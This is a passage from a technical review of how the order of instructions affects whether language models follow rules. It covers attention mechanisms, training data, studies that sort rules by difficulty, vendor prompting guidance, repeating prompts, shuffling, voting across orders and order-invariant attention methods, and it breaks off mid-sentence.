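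For the models that use ALiBi, the predictions were close even though the predicted attention weights did not depend on the meaning of the text. This is good evidence that much of the curve comes from the architecture. The main comparison used texts of only 256 tokens, but the researchers also tested longer ones.

Chowdhury calls the weak middle a structural inevitability, a stronger claim than the mathematics in later work supports. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, show that neither the mask nor the residual connections force a U-shape on their own. They derive conditions under which both ends outweigh the middle, and whether a given model meets those conditions depends on its learned weights and the text. Herasimchyk and colleagues also do not claim that every combination of attention and residual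 weights must produce a U-shape.

### What the training task adds

If training can change the curve, the tasks a model learns should affect its shape. Salvatore and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from scratch on tasks from research on human memory. Each model read lists of 64 random nouns. In free recall, it had to reproduce the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In running span, it had to reproduce only the last *n* nouns, with *n* chosen at random between 1 and 7, so it had to recall the final nouns most often. A third group of models learned both tasks together.

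Models trained on free recall were almost perfectly accurate at every position, but they tended to begin their answers with the first noun, even though the researchers had shuffled the target answers in the training data. Training on running span produced a recency effect because the task needs only short-term recall. When the GPT-2 models learned both tasks, their accuracy became U-shaped. Llama remained almost perfect across the list after learning both, but it tended to begin its answers from either end. A model can therefore clearly favor certain positions without any visible loss of accuracy.

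The preference for the start seems to come from reading in one direction. Salvatore and colleagues gave the free recall task to a recurrent network, which has no causal mask but reads a list one item at a time and carries a summary forward. It showed strong primacy, recalling the beginning of the list almost perfectly. They also tested T5, an encoder-decoder model whose encoder lets every token draw on the tokens before and after it. Its accuracy was flat across list positions, and it was about equally likely to begin its answer with an item from any position. The two models differ in more than reading direction, so the comparison only suggests that direction is the cause.

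In the GPT-2 and Llama models, part of the preference depends on attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. The first token of a text is often one. When the researchers disrupted the layers with the strongest sinks, free recall declined across the list, most of all at the first noun, while running span did not change significantly. In the combined task, the GPT-2 models no longer showed a U-shape. Disrupting attention to other positions did only local damage.

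Wu and colleagues also found that position bias depended on the training data. They trained small attention networks to find the label that belonged to an item in a list of eight. When the correct item was equally likely to be in any position during training, deeper networks favoured the start more, and positional encodings reduced this bias. Networks did worse on items in the middle only when they had a positional encoding and the correct item was always first or last during training.

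### Habits in written text

Real training data may contain the same imbalance, because people often put important information first or last. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, made an early case for this explanation. He gave GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, lists of up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by some unrelated text and an incomplete sentence about one of the people. The model was more accurate on facts near the start or end of the list than on those in the middle. Janik argued that human memory influences how people organise their writing and that models learn the pattern from the text.

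Janik's main evidence concerned recency. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, showed no recency effect even though it had the same kind of positional encoding as the larger ones. GPT-J's accuracy also rose at first as Janik added more meaningless filler between the list and the question. If the encoding simply weakened distant tokens, accuracy should have fallen. But the primacy effect appeared in every Pythia model he tested. These results fit an architectural cause for primacy and a larger role for training in recency, although Janik attributed most of both effects to the training text.

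The content of the filler also mattered. Ten new facts about the same people lowered GPT-J's recall much more than a similar length of repeated "Humpty Dumpty" and eliminated the recency effect. By analogy, a customer's long message about delivery might weaken the effect of the shop's last rule more than an equally long message about fabric would, but Janik tested recall of facts, not rule-following.

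Search models provide more direct evidence that data can create a position bias. These models turn a document into a single vector that a search system can compare with a query. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that relevant content in MS MARCO, a popular training dataset for search, is concentrated at the start of documents. According to *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025), Coelho and colleagues had earlier attributed the resulting bias partly to the inverted pyramid, the journalistic habit of putting the main facts first.

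*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) compared models before and after this kind of training. The study split each document into ten equal segments and measured how closely each segment's vector resembled the vector for the whole document. In ModernBERT-base, the gap between the best- and worst-represented segments was 0.032 before training for search and 0.259 after training on data that favoured the beginning. The original tendencies were weak and differed from model to model, and the new data overrode them.

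The example requests and replies that teach a model to follow instructions may have a similar slant. If their writers usually start with the main task and end with the required format, the model gets more practice with important instructions at the beginning and end of a request. This is a conjecture that could be tested by counting where the important instructions appear in such data. If true, it would help explain why position bias differs between models, since companies train on different examples.

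### From recall to following rules

None of these accounts is about following rules. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how much each token influences the prediction of the first token after the input, and left the link to task performance for future work. Janik, like Salvatore and colleagues, tested whether a model could reproduce an item from a list. A rule has to stay in effect throughout the reply. The shop's ban on exclamation marks applies to every sentence, its word limit requires some kind of running count, and the ticket number matters only at the end.

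Each token the model writes also increases its distance from the rules, so an advantage that the last rule has at the first word of the reply may be gone by the hundredth. Vasileva's results suggest that a model can retrieve a rule and still not follow it.

The causal mask plausibly explains the primacy effect in IFScale's long lists. If the recency effect mostly benefits whatever comes after the list, it isn't surprising that the last words in the list have no similar advantage. But the theory alone doesn't explain why the bias grows as a model begins to fail. Elder and colleagues also found no drop in the middle, so their results don't fit a U-shaped curve.

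Reasoning may weaken the effect of a model's architecture on its position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds a pronounced bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters but almost none in models that write out their reasoning before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode. This is possibly because such models can restate the relevant information close to their answers. But reasoning doesn't always remove the bias when a model follows rules. In the test by Purpura and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 8B followed early rules more often, although it also reasons before answering.

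The differences in direction are the hardest to explain. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025), a study of question answering in several languages, likewise concludes that position bias depends mainly on the model. Architecture could explain some of the differences, because models vary in depth and in how strongly each layer relies on its residual connection. But a measured influence curve doesn't reliably predict which rules a model will follow. Herasimchyk and colleagues found a U-shaped curve in the base version of Qwen3 8B, while Purpura and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B followed rules less often towards the end of the list.

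Architecture alone also can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured late rules in one test and early ones in IFScale. Its attention mask, position encoding and learned weights were presumably the same in both tests, so the reversal must come from the prompts, whether through the kind of rule, the length of the list or the text around it.

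## Is there a best order for a list of rules?

No order has proved best for every model. The main evidence for a preferred order is *Order Matters*, in which Zeng and colleagues found that models generally followed more rules when the hardest came first. For the model they report in most detail, this order beat a random one by about four percentage points when all the rules were in a single prompt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give developers conflicting advice on where to put rules. Repeating the rules would avoid having to choose where to put them, but researchers have tested repetition mostly on questions.

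### Sorting rules by difficulty

Zeng and colleagues, at Fudan University and Ant Group, took 200 tasks from three existing collections. They attached ten combinations of seven rules to each task and put each combination in twelve orders, which gave 24,000 prompts. The rules came from 25 types, such as a word limit, a required title, a ban on commas or a demand to reply in a given language. Each type had eight wordings, so the results don't depend on one phrasing. A second set of prompts used nine rules. They tested six models: Llama 3 8B and 70B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini.

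The researchers measured a rule's difficulty by how often models broke rules of its type in the test data. They then described each order with the Constraint Difficulty Distribution Index (CDDI), which compares every pair of rules in the list. A pair is concordant if the harder rule comes first and discordant if the easier one does. For *n* rules:

$$\text{CDDI} = \frac{2\,(\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs})}{n(n-1)}$$

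The index is 1 when the rules run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run from easiest to hardest. Suppose the furniture shop has four rules, and the word limit is the hardest, followed by the delivery-date ban, the first name and the ticket number. If the developer lists them in that order but swaps the first two, one of the six pairs is discordant and five are concordant, so the index is 2 × (5 − 1) / (4 × 3) = 0.67.

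Very different orders can have the same index. Of the 5,040 possible orders of seven rules, one scores 1, one scores −1 and 573 score −0.05. Zeng and colleagues used −0.05 to represent a random order. To check whether orders with the same score behave alike, they ran Llama 3 8B three times with different orders at that value. Rule-level accuracy was 56.0%, 55.5% and 56.9%. They cite a high p-value as evidence that the differences are negligible. It can't prove that, but the spread of 1.4 points is small compared with the gap between the two extreme orders.

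In the one-turn version, the models received the task and all the rules in a single prompt. In the multi-turn version, the user gave the task first and then added one rule per turn, and the researchers scored only the final reply.

### What changed when the hardest rules came first

These are the results for Llama 3 8B with seven rules, in per cent. The rule types run from hardest to easiest in the researchers' ranking.

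| Rule type | One turn, easiest first | One turn, hardest first | Multi-turn, easiest first | Multi-turn, hardest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 27.5 | 30.0 | 62.6 | 44.1 |
| Language | 28.2 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 70.9 |
| Punctuation | 23.3 | 53.1 | 54.2 | 69.6 |
| Format | 71.1 | 78.0 | 21.6 | 81.4 |
| Keywords | 68.6 | 77.2 | 57.8 | 85.1 |
| Letter case | 49.6 | 59.2 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Start and end | 62.9 | 57.4 | 10.8 | 72.6 |
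| Content | 81.2 | 74.6 | 16.6 | 87.2 |
| **Rule-level accuracy** | 53.3 | 61.0 | 44.5 | 70.7 |
| **All-rules accuracy** | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

In a single turn, rule-level accuracy was almost eight points higher with the hardest rules first than with the easiest first. Near-random orders scored about 57%, so a developer with an unsorted list would gain about four points by putting the hardest rules first. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gap between the two sorted orders was about five points. Llama 3 70B's accuracy clearly depended on order only when the list grew to nine rules.

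The share of replies that followed every rule hardly changed with the order. Of the 2,000 one-turn replies in each order, 39 followed every rule when the easiest came first, and 70 did when the hardest came first. Even in the better order, more than 96% of replies broke at least one rule.

Order mattered much more in the multi-turn version, where all the models gained about ten points or more and both Llama 3 models gained about 25. Vasileva cites this study for an effect of up to 25%, a figure that appears to come from this version. A list in a system prompt is closer to the one-turn version, where the largest gap was about seven or eight points. The hardest-first order also wasn't the best on every measure. In the multi-turn version, all-rules accuracy for Llama 3 8B peaked at 6.0% at an index of 0.8 and fell to 4.0% at 1.

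### Is difficulty the reason?

Language and punctuation rules account for most of the one-turn gain. The published percentages are precise enough to work out that the test contained 1,000 rules of each of these two types, out of 14,000 rules per order. With the hardest rules first, Llama 3 8B followed a net 1,071 more rules, and these two types made up 687 of them, or 64%. Accuracy on the other six types combined rose by about three points.

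A primacy effect could explain much of this pattern, without difficulty playing a role. Length, language and punctuation rules come early in the hardest-first order, while content and start-and-end rules come early in the easiest-first order. All five types did better when they came early. Total accuracy was higher in the hardest-first order because language and punctuation rules gained 39 and 30 points when placed early, while content and start-and-end rules lost only about six points when placed late.

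Keyword and letter-case rules don't fit this explanation. Both are in the easier half of the ranking, so they generally moved later in the hardest-first order, yet both improved by nearly ten points. Perhaps they improved because different rules were next to them.

If primacy is the main cause, putting the hardest rules first could backfire for a model that follows later rules better, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in the test by Purpura and colleagues. The hardest rules would be where that model is weakest.

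Another possible explanation is how much of the reply a rule governs. A language rule or a ban on commas applies to every sentence, whereas a content rule may require only a postscript. SIFo, an earlier test that Zeng and colleagues discuss, sorted its rules by how much text they affect. Letter case is again an exception, because a rule to write everything in capitals applies to the whole reply. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by including easy rules that apply throughout and hard rules that concern a single sentence.

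The difficulty ranking doesn't quite match Llama 3 8B's behaviour, so the "hardest first" order didn't put the rules exactly in order of difficulty for this model. The ranking rates format rules as harder than letter-case rules, but when the rules came in near-random order in a single turn, the model followed about 75% of the format rules and only 52% of the letter-case rules.

In the multi-turn version, the gain came from the end of the list instead. Format, content and start-and-end rules supplied about 90% of it. Content and start-and-end rules are the easiest types, so they arrive in the final turns when the hardest rules come first. When they arrived early, the model could drop them in any later turn. For example, it had to keep a postscript added in the first turn through six rewrites. Llama 3 8B also followed more of the length rules when they arrived last (62.6%) than when they arrived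 first (44.1%).

Models still followed language and punctuation rules somewhat better when they arrived early, so recency isn't the whole explanation. Broadly, though, hard rules benefited from coming early in a single turn, while easy rules benefited from coming late over several turns. Both setups favour putting the hardest rules first, apparently for different reasons.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer ones. Vasileva comes closest, with shuffled lists of two to twelve rules. The correlation between a rule's place and whether the model followed it averaged 0.029 in magnitude and was statistically significant at only five of the eleven list lengths. Its direction also varied, with early rules followed more often in lists of five and ten, and late rules more often in lists of three and eleven.

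Vasileva stresses that place explained less than 0.5% of the variance at any length. That figure makes the effect sound smaller than it may be. The largest correlation was −0.073, in lists of five. If models followed about half of those rules, the standard deviation of the outcome is 0.5, and that of the five places is 1.41. The drop from first place to last is then

$$4 \times \frac{0.073 \times 0.5}{1.41} \approx 0.10,$$

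or about ten points. The changes in direction are better evidence against a stable bias than the share of variance is.

This result also doesn't test the hardest-first order, because Vasileva's lists were in random order. If models follow language rules better early in a list and other rules better late, the two effects could cancel out in a correlation that pools all types, and sorting by type would still help.

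### What the attribution study measured

Zeng and colleagues also tried to explain the effect by estimating how much each rule influenced Llama 3 8B's replies. The importance of a prompt token *x* to a reply token *y* is the fall in the model's confidence in *y* when *x* is missing:

$$I_{x,y} = p(y \mid \text{all earlier tokens}) - p(y \mid \text{all earlier tokens except } x)$$

Removing every prompt token in turn would take too much computation, so the researchers estimated the change using the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in the vector that represents *x*. For each reply token, they rescaled the scores so that the highest was 10. A rule's weight is the sum of its tokens' scores, averaged over the reply.

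They applied this method to 200 prompts in three orders: hardest first, easiest first and near-random. In near-random orders, all positions in the list had similar weight. In the two sorted orders, the weights rose and fell in steps, without the weak middle seen in long documents. The rules had the greatest total weight in the hardest-first order. Except for content and start-and-end rules, every type also had its highest weight in that order. The model also followed those two types less often in that order.

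The weights that Zeng and colleagues describe as attention measure how sensitive the output is to each token. That sensitivity depends on every part of the network, not just the attention weights inside it. Zeng and colleagues say that their measure correlates strongly with accuracy, but they base this on a comparison of eight rule types across three orders and give no correlation coefficient.

A high weight could also be a result of compliance instead of its cause. The researchers calculated the weights from replies the model had already written. If a reply is in French because a rule required French, almost every word depends on that rule, so the rule will score highly. If the model ignored the rule and wrote in English, the same rule will probably score low. Weight and compliance would therefore be correlated even if something else determined whether the model obeyed.

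Some rules may also have little effect on a model's confidence even when the model follows them. The furniture shop's ban on exclamation marks matters mainly at the ends of sentences, and removing it barely lowers the model's confidence if it would have written a full stop anyway. A stronger test would increase one rule's influence inside the model without changing the prompt, then check whether compliance rises. The comparison of orders is stronger evidence of cause and effect because the researchers changed the order themselves.

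### What developers' guides recommend

Most published advice is about where to put a block of rules relative to a long document, such as a forty-page delivery policy, rather than how to order the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* recommends placing the instructions both before and after the document, or before it if they appear only once. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting long documents above the instructions when the input exceeds about 20,000 tokens.

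The two companies therefore disagree about where a single copy of the rules should go. Both could be right about their own models, since the direction of position bias varies between models. Neither guide publishes the data behind its advice, although OpenAI attributes its recommendation to internal testing. An earlier edition of Anthropic's guide reported that placing the question at the end improved answers by up to 30% in tests, especially with several complex documents. The current section on long inputs gives no figure. The 30% figure is a maximum and concerns the quality of answers to a question, so it is little evidence about compliance with a list of rules.

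Google's guides for Gemini 3 are harder to reconcile. In the guide for Vertex AI, its cloud platform, Google warns that the model may drop prohibitions, formatting rules and numerical limits that appear too early in a complex request, and recommends putting them at the end. Google's *プロンプト設計戦略*, the Japanese edition of its general prompt design guide, recommends putting important behavioural rules and the required output format in the system instruction or at the start of the user's prompt. The general guide may be meant for standing rules and the Vertex guide for the details of a single request, but both cover rules about output format.

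The Vertex advice also conflicts with the hardest-first order. Word limits and bans on punctuation are among the hardest rules in *Order Matters*, so Zeng and colleagues would put them first, while Google would put them last. In single-turn tests, Llama 3 8B followed punctuation rules much better when they were near the top. The multi-turn results are consistent with Google's advice for a word limit that arrives in a later turn. Nobody has published the same comparison for Gemini 3.

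Advice to put important rules last may also draw on how models handle contradictions. OpenAI notes that GPT-4.1 tends to follow the later of two conflicting instructions, and *ConInstruct* (2025) found a similar tendency. These findings don't show which position is best for a rule that doesn't conflict with any other.

Google's *Prompt design strategies* suggests trying several orders and comparing the responses. This is sensible but takes more data than a developer might expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 57% to 61%, a test needs about 2,400 judgements per order, each on whether a reply followed a single rule. With seven rules per reply, that is about 340 replies per order. In practice the test needs more, because failures within one reply tend to occur together.

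### Repeating the prompt or the rules

A developer can also include the rules twice. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested the simplest version, repeating the whole prompt twice in a row. They used seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek and seven sets of questions. Three of the sets were multiple choice, and they ran each of these both with the question first and with the options first, for a total of 70 comparisons.

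When the models answered without reasoning first, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but a method with no effect would have produced only about seven significant differences, split roughly evenly between gains and losses. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length as the repeated version didn't improve accuracy, so the extra length alone can't explain the gain.

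The proposed explanation is the causal mask, which prevents the model from using later rules when it processes earlier ones. If the shop's list appears twice, the model can use all five rules in the first copy when it processes the word limit in the second. The same is true for every other rule in the second copy, and the model can use that fuller version when it writes the reply.

The results fit this account. In one task, the model read 50 names and then had to give the 25th, so on a single reading it processed the names before it reached the request. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21.3% to 97.3%. Repetition also helped more when the answer options came before the question than when they came after it. However, a second copy also gives the model another chance to use the same information, and the padding test doesn't separate this from the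 benefit of seeing the whole prompt.

Repetition may help independent rules less than it helps such questions. The model doesn't need the ticket-number rule to interpret a ban on exclamation marks. Using the ticket-number rule and the word limit together could help, because the ticket number takes up some of the eighty words. Repetition might therefore help most with rules that interact.

Reasoning seems to remove most of the advantage of repetition. When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 comparisons, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the other 22. They suggest that models already restate parts of the prompt when they reason. Many newer models reason by default. According to Anthropic, thinking is always on in Claude Opus 5.5, although the model may answer easy requests directly. Results from models released in 2024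 and early 2025 that answered without reasoning may therefore overstate how much repetition helps now.

Repeating only part of the prompt has produced weaker results. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated just the question on three reading and question-answering datasets and found neither a gain nor a loss. This is compatible with the mask explanation, because if both copies of the question come after the passage, the model still processes the passage without access to the question.

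*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024) directly tested repeating a rule. Models had to judge from a social media post whether its writer was depressed and answer only yes or no. The researchers then ended the prompt with a second, reworded request for only the yes-or-no label. Performance rose by more than 10% for the models that improved most, all based on Mistral, and by about 1–2% for most others. It fell for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test used 1,000 posts, so changes of one or two points could be due to chance. It also measured success at the task, so it doesn't directly show how often each model obeyed the rule.

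The 22-point gain in MMMT-IF, the 20-turn test that Kutomanov describes, is closer to what a rule list involves, but the repeated rules in that test had been scattered through a long conversation. Developers already use similar reminders. A template in Google's *Overview of prompting strategies* ends with a recap of the main constraints and the output format. Anthropic suggests resending its instruction about parallel tool calls after each round of results when Claude Fable 5.1 works on long tasks that use tools.

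For a short list in a single prompt, a fair test would put the same rules at the top, at the bottom, or in both places, and count how often the model follows each rule. The shop's second copy would add only about thirty words, but repeating a system prompt of several thousand words would roughly double the input. Leviathan and colleagues measured no added delay in most cases, but Anthropic's models responded more slowly when the repeated prompts were very long.

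## What does shuffling the rules achieve?

In a test, shuffling the rules separates the effect of a rule's position from the effect of the rule itself. In training, it shows a model the same kinds of rules in many orders, in the hope that it learns to ignore order. In a finished product, shuffling the rules at each call to the model spreads failures more evenly across the rules but doesn't by itself reduce their number. Running the model with several orders and combining the results can reduce errors, mainly for yes/no judgements.

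### Separating position from quality

Ordinary usage logs are a poor guide to position bias, because developers don't place rules at random. If the furniture shop's assistant follows its first rule more often than its fifth, the position may be the cause, or the developer may have put the simplest rule first.

Such a gap can be misleading, as a September 2026 preprint about web pages rather than rules illustrates. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.4 answer everyday questions by searching the web, with each search returning five pages. The agent cited 85.1% of the pages that ranked first when they first appeared and 42.8% of those that ranked fifth, a gap of 42.3 points. But search engines tend to put better pages first. Selvam and Ghosh therefore took 113 pairs of pages from the same search that seemed to support the same fact, swapped the positions of the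 two pages, and had the model write its final answer again with the rest of the conversation unchanged.

Placing a page above its rival raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In another 56 pairs, the difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of 5.4. Most swaps moved a page by less than the distance from first to fifth place, so subtracting the swap effect from the raw gap between those places doesn't show how much of the gap came from quality. Even so, the raw gap is not evidence that position has an effect that large.

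The equivalent test for rules puts every rule in every position equally often. For five rules, this takes only five versions of the prompt. The developer starts with any order and moves the first rule to the end to make each new version. But this rotation keeps most neighbouring rules together, so random orders are better when one rule might affect the next.

The test also needs a baseline of repeated runs with no change in order. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated 120 answers from identical inputs, 15% switched between citing the page and not citing it. A similar rate of change after a shuffle could therefore be random variation alone. In *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, Wang and colleagues limited this variation by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words.

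Average accuracy can hide the effect of order. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* defines the ideal as performance that stays about the same in any order. A model can meet that standard even if many of its individual answers change, provided that as many become wrong as become right. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) therefore reports both average accuracy across orders and the share of multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly in every order tested.

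Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, propose a finer measure that needs no correct answers. It is the variance of the model's probability for each option across orders π, averaged over the *n* options:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Var}_{\pi}\big(P(\text{option } i \mid \text{order } \pi)\big)$$

Suppose a model that checks replies gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one order of the rules and 0.6 under another. The verdict is "yes" both times, so counting changed verdicts would miss the effect of the order, but *B* is 0.0225.

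The test should use the real rules. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave model judges two identical answers in both orders, and they declared a tie every time. But order affected the same judges' verdicts when only one answer displayed citations. A test with interchangeable placeholder rules could miss a bias in the same way.

### Shuffling at each call

Suppose we test the shop's assistant and find these compliance rates (the numbers are invented). The last two columns show failures in 1,000 replies, first for a rule that always stays in that slot, then for any one rule when the developer shuffles the list at each call.

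| Slot | Compliance | Failures, fixed order | Failures per rule, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50 | 140 |
| 2 | 85% | 150 | 140 |
| 3 | 75% | 250 | 140 |
| 4 | 85% | 150 | 140 |
| 5 | 90% | 100 | 140 |
| **Total** | | **700** | **700** |

In the fixed order, the rule in slot three fails 25% of the time. With shuffling, every rule fails 14% of the time on average, and the total is unchanged. If the slots affect all rules alike and failures are independent, the chance that a reply follows all five rules is also the same in every order:

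$$0.95 \times 0.85 \times 0.75 \times 0.85 \times 0.90 \approx 46\%$$

Whether shuffling is worth doing depends on which rule is in which slot. Shuffling cuts the failure rate of the ban on promising a delivery date from 25% to 14% if the ban would otherwise be in slot three, but raises it from 5% to 14% if the ban would otherwise be in slot one. A developer who knows the failure rate for each slot can do better with a fixed order that puts the most important rule first and the least important third. For a developer who doesn't know the rates, shuffling avoids the risk of always having an important rule in the worst slot.

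In practice, position may affect some rules more than others, as Zeng and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B suggest. If so, the total number of failures depends on the order of the rules, and shuffling gives the average over all orders, which falls between the best and worst. For that model, shuffling would lose the gain from putting the hardest rules first.

Reshuffling the rules before every reply lowers the average chance that a rule is followed throughout a conversation. At the same slot rates, the chance that a rule in a fixed order is followed in all ten replies of a conversation ranges from 60% in slot one to 6% in slot three, with an average of 28%. With a new order for every reply, the chance is 22% for every rule, because each rule keeps passing through the weak slot. Shuffling once per conversation keeps the average at 28% and still treats the rules equally. It also gives a persistent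 user fewer new orders to try.

### Voting over several orders

Shuffling can reduce error when the model makes the same judgement under several orders and the majority decides. This suits a guardrail model, which reads a list of rules and judges whether a text breaks any of them. Suppose the shop runs one to check each reply before the customer sees it, and its yes/no verdict is right 86% of the time. With three orders and independent errors, the majority is right when at least two verdicts are:

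$$0.86^3 + 3 \times 0.86^2 \times 0.14 \approx 95\%$$

Repeating the call in one fixed order would give a smaller gain if the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Changing the order helps to the extent that it changes which mistakes occur. But many errors have nothing to do with order. A guardrail model that doesn't recognise "it should be with you by Friday" as a promise will probably miss it wherever the rule appears. If half of the errors occur in every order, the majority is right about 91% of the time instead of 95%. If all of them do, voting doesn't improve accuracy. Voting can even make the result worse in individual cases, because a text that the model judges correctly in only a minority of orders will usually get the wrong verdict.

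The measured gains are modest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, tested models on RewardBench, in which a judge picks the better of two responses. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Model and test set | Better response first | Better response second | One random order | Combined over orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, full set | 67.5 | 66.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
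| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 80.3 | 66.0 | 65.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B, full set | 61.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 61.3 |
| Qwen1.5 7B, reasoning | 62.1 | 54.3 | 59.3 | 58.2 |

Combining orders beat a single random order in three of the four rows, by at most 3.7 points. Even that gain is doubtful, because the random-order baseline may be misleadingly low. A random order should score about midway between the two fixed orders, or about 73% for Llama 3 8B on reasoning, but the reported score is 65.3%, lower than either fixed order. Also, two responses can be ordered only two ways, so if the verdicts disagree there is no majority, and the result depends on the model's confidence in each.

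Newer models still change their verdicts when the options are reordered. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a machine-learning experiment with a version containing a deliberate flaw, and they often chose correctly in one order but not in the other. The correct choices were rarely luck, since the more capable models identified the flaw in their explanations in more than 86% of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92.0%. A disagreement between orders is therefore a useful warning, and a person or another model could read both explanations instead of counting votes.

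Voting doesn't carry over directly to written replies. Three replies written under three rule orders may each break a different rule, and there is no majority reply to send. The shop could generate three replies and use a checker to select one that follows all five rules. With a perfect checker and independent failures, the chance of getting a fully compliant reply would rise from 46% to about 85%. But that gain comes from making three attempts, so three varied replies under one rule order would do just as well.

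Each order of the rules needs its own call to the model, so voting over every possible order takes 120 calls for five rules and more than 3.6 million for ten. A developer can instead sample a few orders at random, as Guda and colleagues describe, or average over rotations of the list, one of the methods that *Hearing the Order* (2025) reviews. Either method makes the verdict more stable, but only a vote over every possible order makes it independent of the rules' original order.

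### Taking order out of the computation

Another approach changes the model's computation so that a single call gives the same result for any order. One version, set-based prompting, changes both the positional encoding and the causal mask (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024, *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*).

The developer first marks the items whose order shouldn't matter. If the shop's introduction ends at position 20, the software numbers the tokens of each rule from 21, as though every rule came directly after the introduction. A modified attention mask stops tokens in one rule from using information from any other rule, while the text after the list can use all of them. Attention computes a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so swapping two rules leaves the output unchanged. McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove that the output is the same for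 any order of the marked items.

The proof guarantees that the output will be the same whatever the order, but not that it will be good. On two multiple-choice tests, accuracy mostly stayed within the range that ordinary prompts produced across different orders of the options. Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, was about as low as with ordinary prompts in the worst order. The researchers suggest that quality may drop because the model does less computation, processes each item without information from the others, and receives input unlike anything in its training.

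Longer lists appear to make the loss much worse. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B find an answer in a set of documents. With set-based prompting, its accuracy was 42.5% with 10 documents and 14.1% with 30, while the unmodified model stayed above 50% at both lengths. On MMLU, the model averaged 31.6% with set-based prompting, compared with 65.5% for the unmodified model and 25% for guessing. This loss is much larger than the one McIlroy-Young and colleagues found, possibly in part because they had removed the letters from the options.

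Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can repair some of the damage. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained two Llama 2 7B models on questions in the set-based format. On a test not used in this training, the fine-tuned models were more accurate under set-based prompting than the original models were, even when the original models got credit for a correct answer in either of two orders. The gain depended on penalising the model whenever a wrong option scored nearly as high as the right one, and standard training lowered accuracy. Egressy and Stühmer also fine-tune models to work with order-free inputs, again only for multiple-choice questions. Small rounding differences would break their method's guarantee, so it needs higher numerical precision, which slows it down.

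Isolating items from one another is a particular problem for rules that interact, such as the shop's word limit and its ticket number requirement. PINE, a method from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, lets items influence each other in both directions and assigns positions by relevance instead of input order. Inference took about twice as long as normal with two responses and eight times as long with 20 documents. One test was fairly similar to following a list of rules. The model had to generate a molecule with several given properties, and PINE improved five of the six measures.

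PINE's guarantee can fail in practice. Yoon and colleagues found that, with 30 documents, rounding made about 42% of the relevance scores indistinguishable from others, so the input order could still matter. Their method, RoToR, sorts the items into a fixed order, such as alphabetical. It was faster than PINE and scored about 59% with 30 documents on Llama 3.1 8B.

A developer without access to the model's internals could imitate the simplest part of RoToR by always sorting the rules alphabetically before sending them. The reply would then no longer depend on the order in which colleagues had added the rules. But the rule that came third alphabetically would still be in the weak slot, so the model would still treat the rules unequally.

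More recent methods have similar trade-offs. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) reports that two small models for recommending films and books produce nearly identical rankings whatever order the items are listed in. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that blocks attention between items, with a separate configuration for tasks in which the items must interact. The evidence for all these methods comes from tasks such as answering questions, judging and recommending, so their effect on compliance with a list of rules is unknown. They also require control over the model's attention mask and positions, so a developer who can only send text to a closed model can't use them. Numbering the rules also reintroduces an order, even with these methods.

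### What shuffling costs

Shuffling the rules at each call can change what they require when one rule overrides another or makes an exception to it. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem with options such as "None of the above", which make sense only at the end. Yoon and colleagues tried to handle such cases automatically by running both the original model and the order-free one and usually taking the more confident answer. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.5% for the original model alone. For a rule list, it is simpler to keep dependent rules together in a block, in their proper order, and shuffle only the blocks.

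Shuffling also weakens prompt caching, in which a service stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. The stored results for each token depend on the text before it, so a change in the rules' order makes the results for all later text useless. Guda and colleagues calculate the share of input tokens that caching can save over *k* orders:

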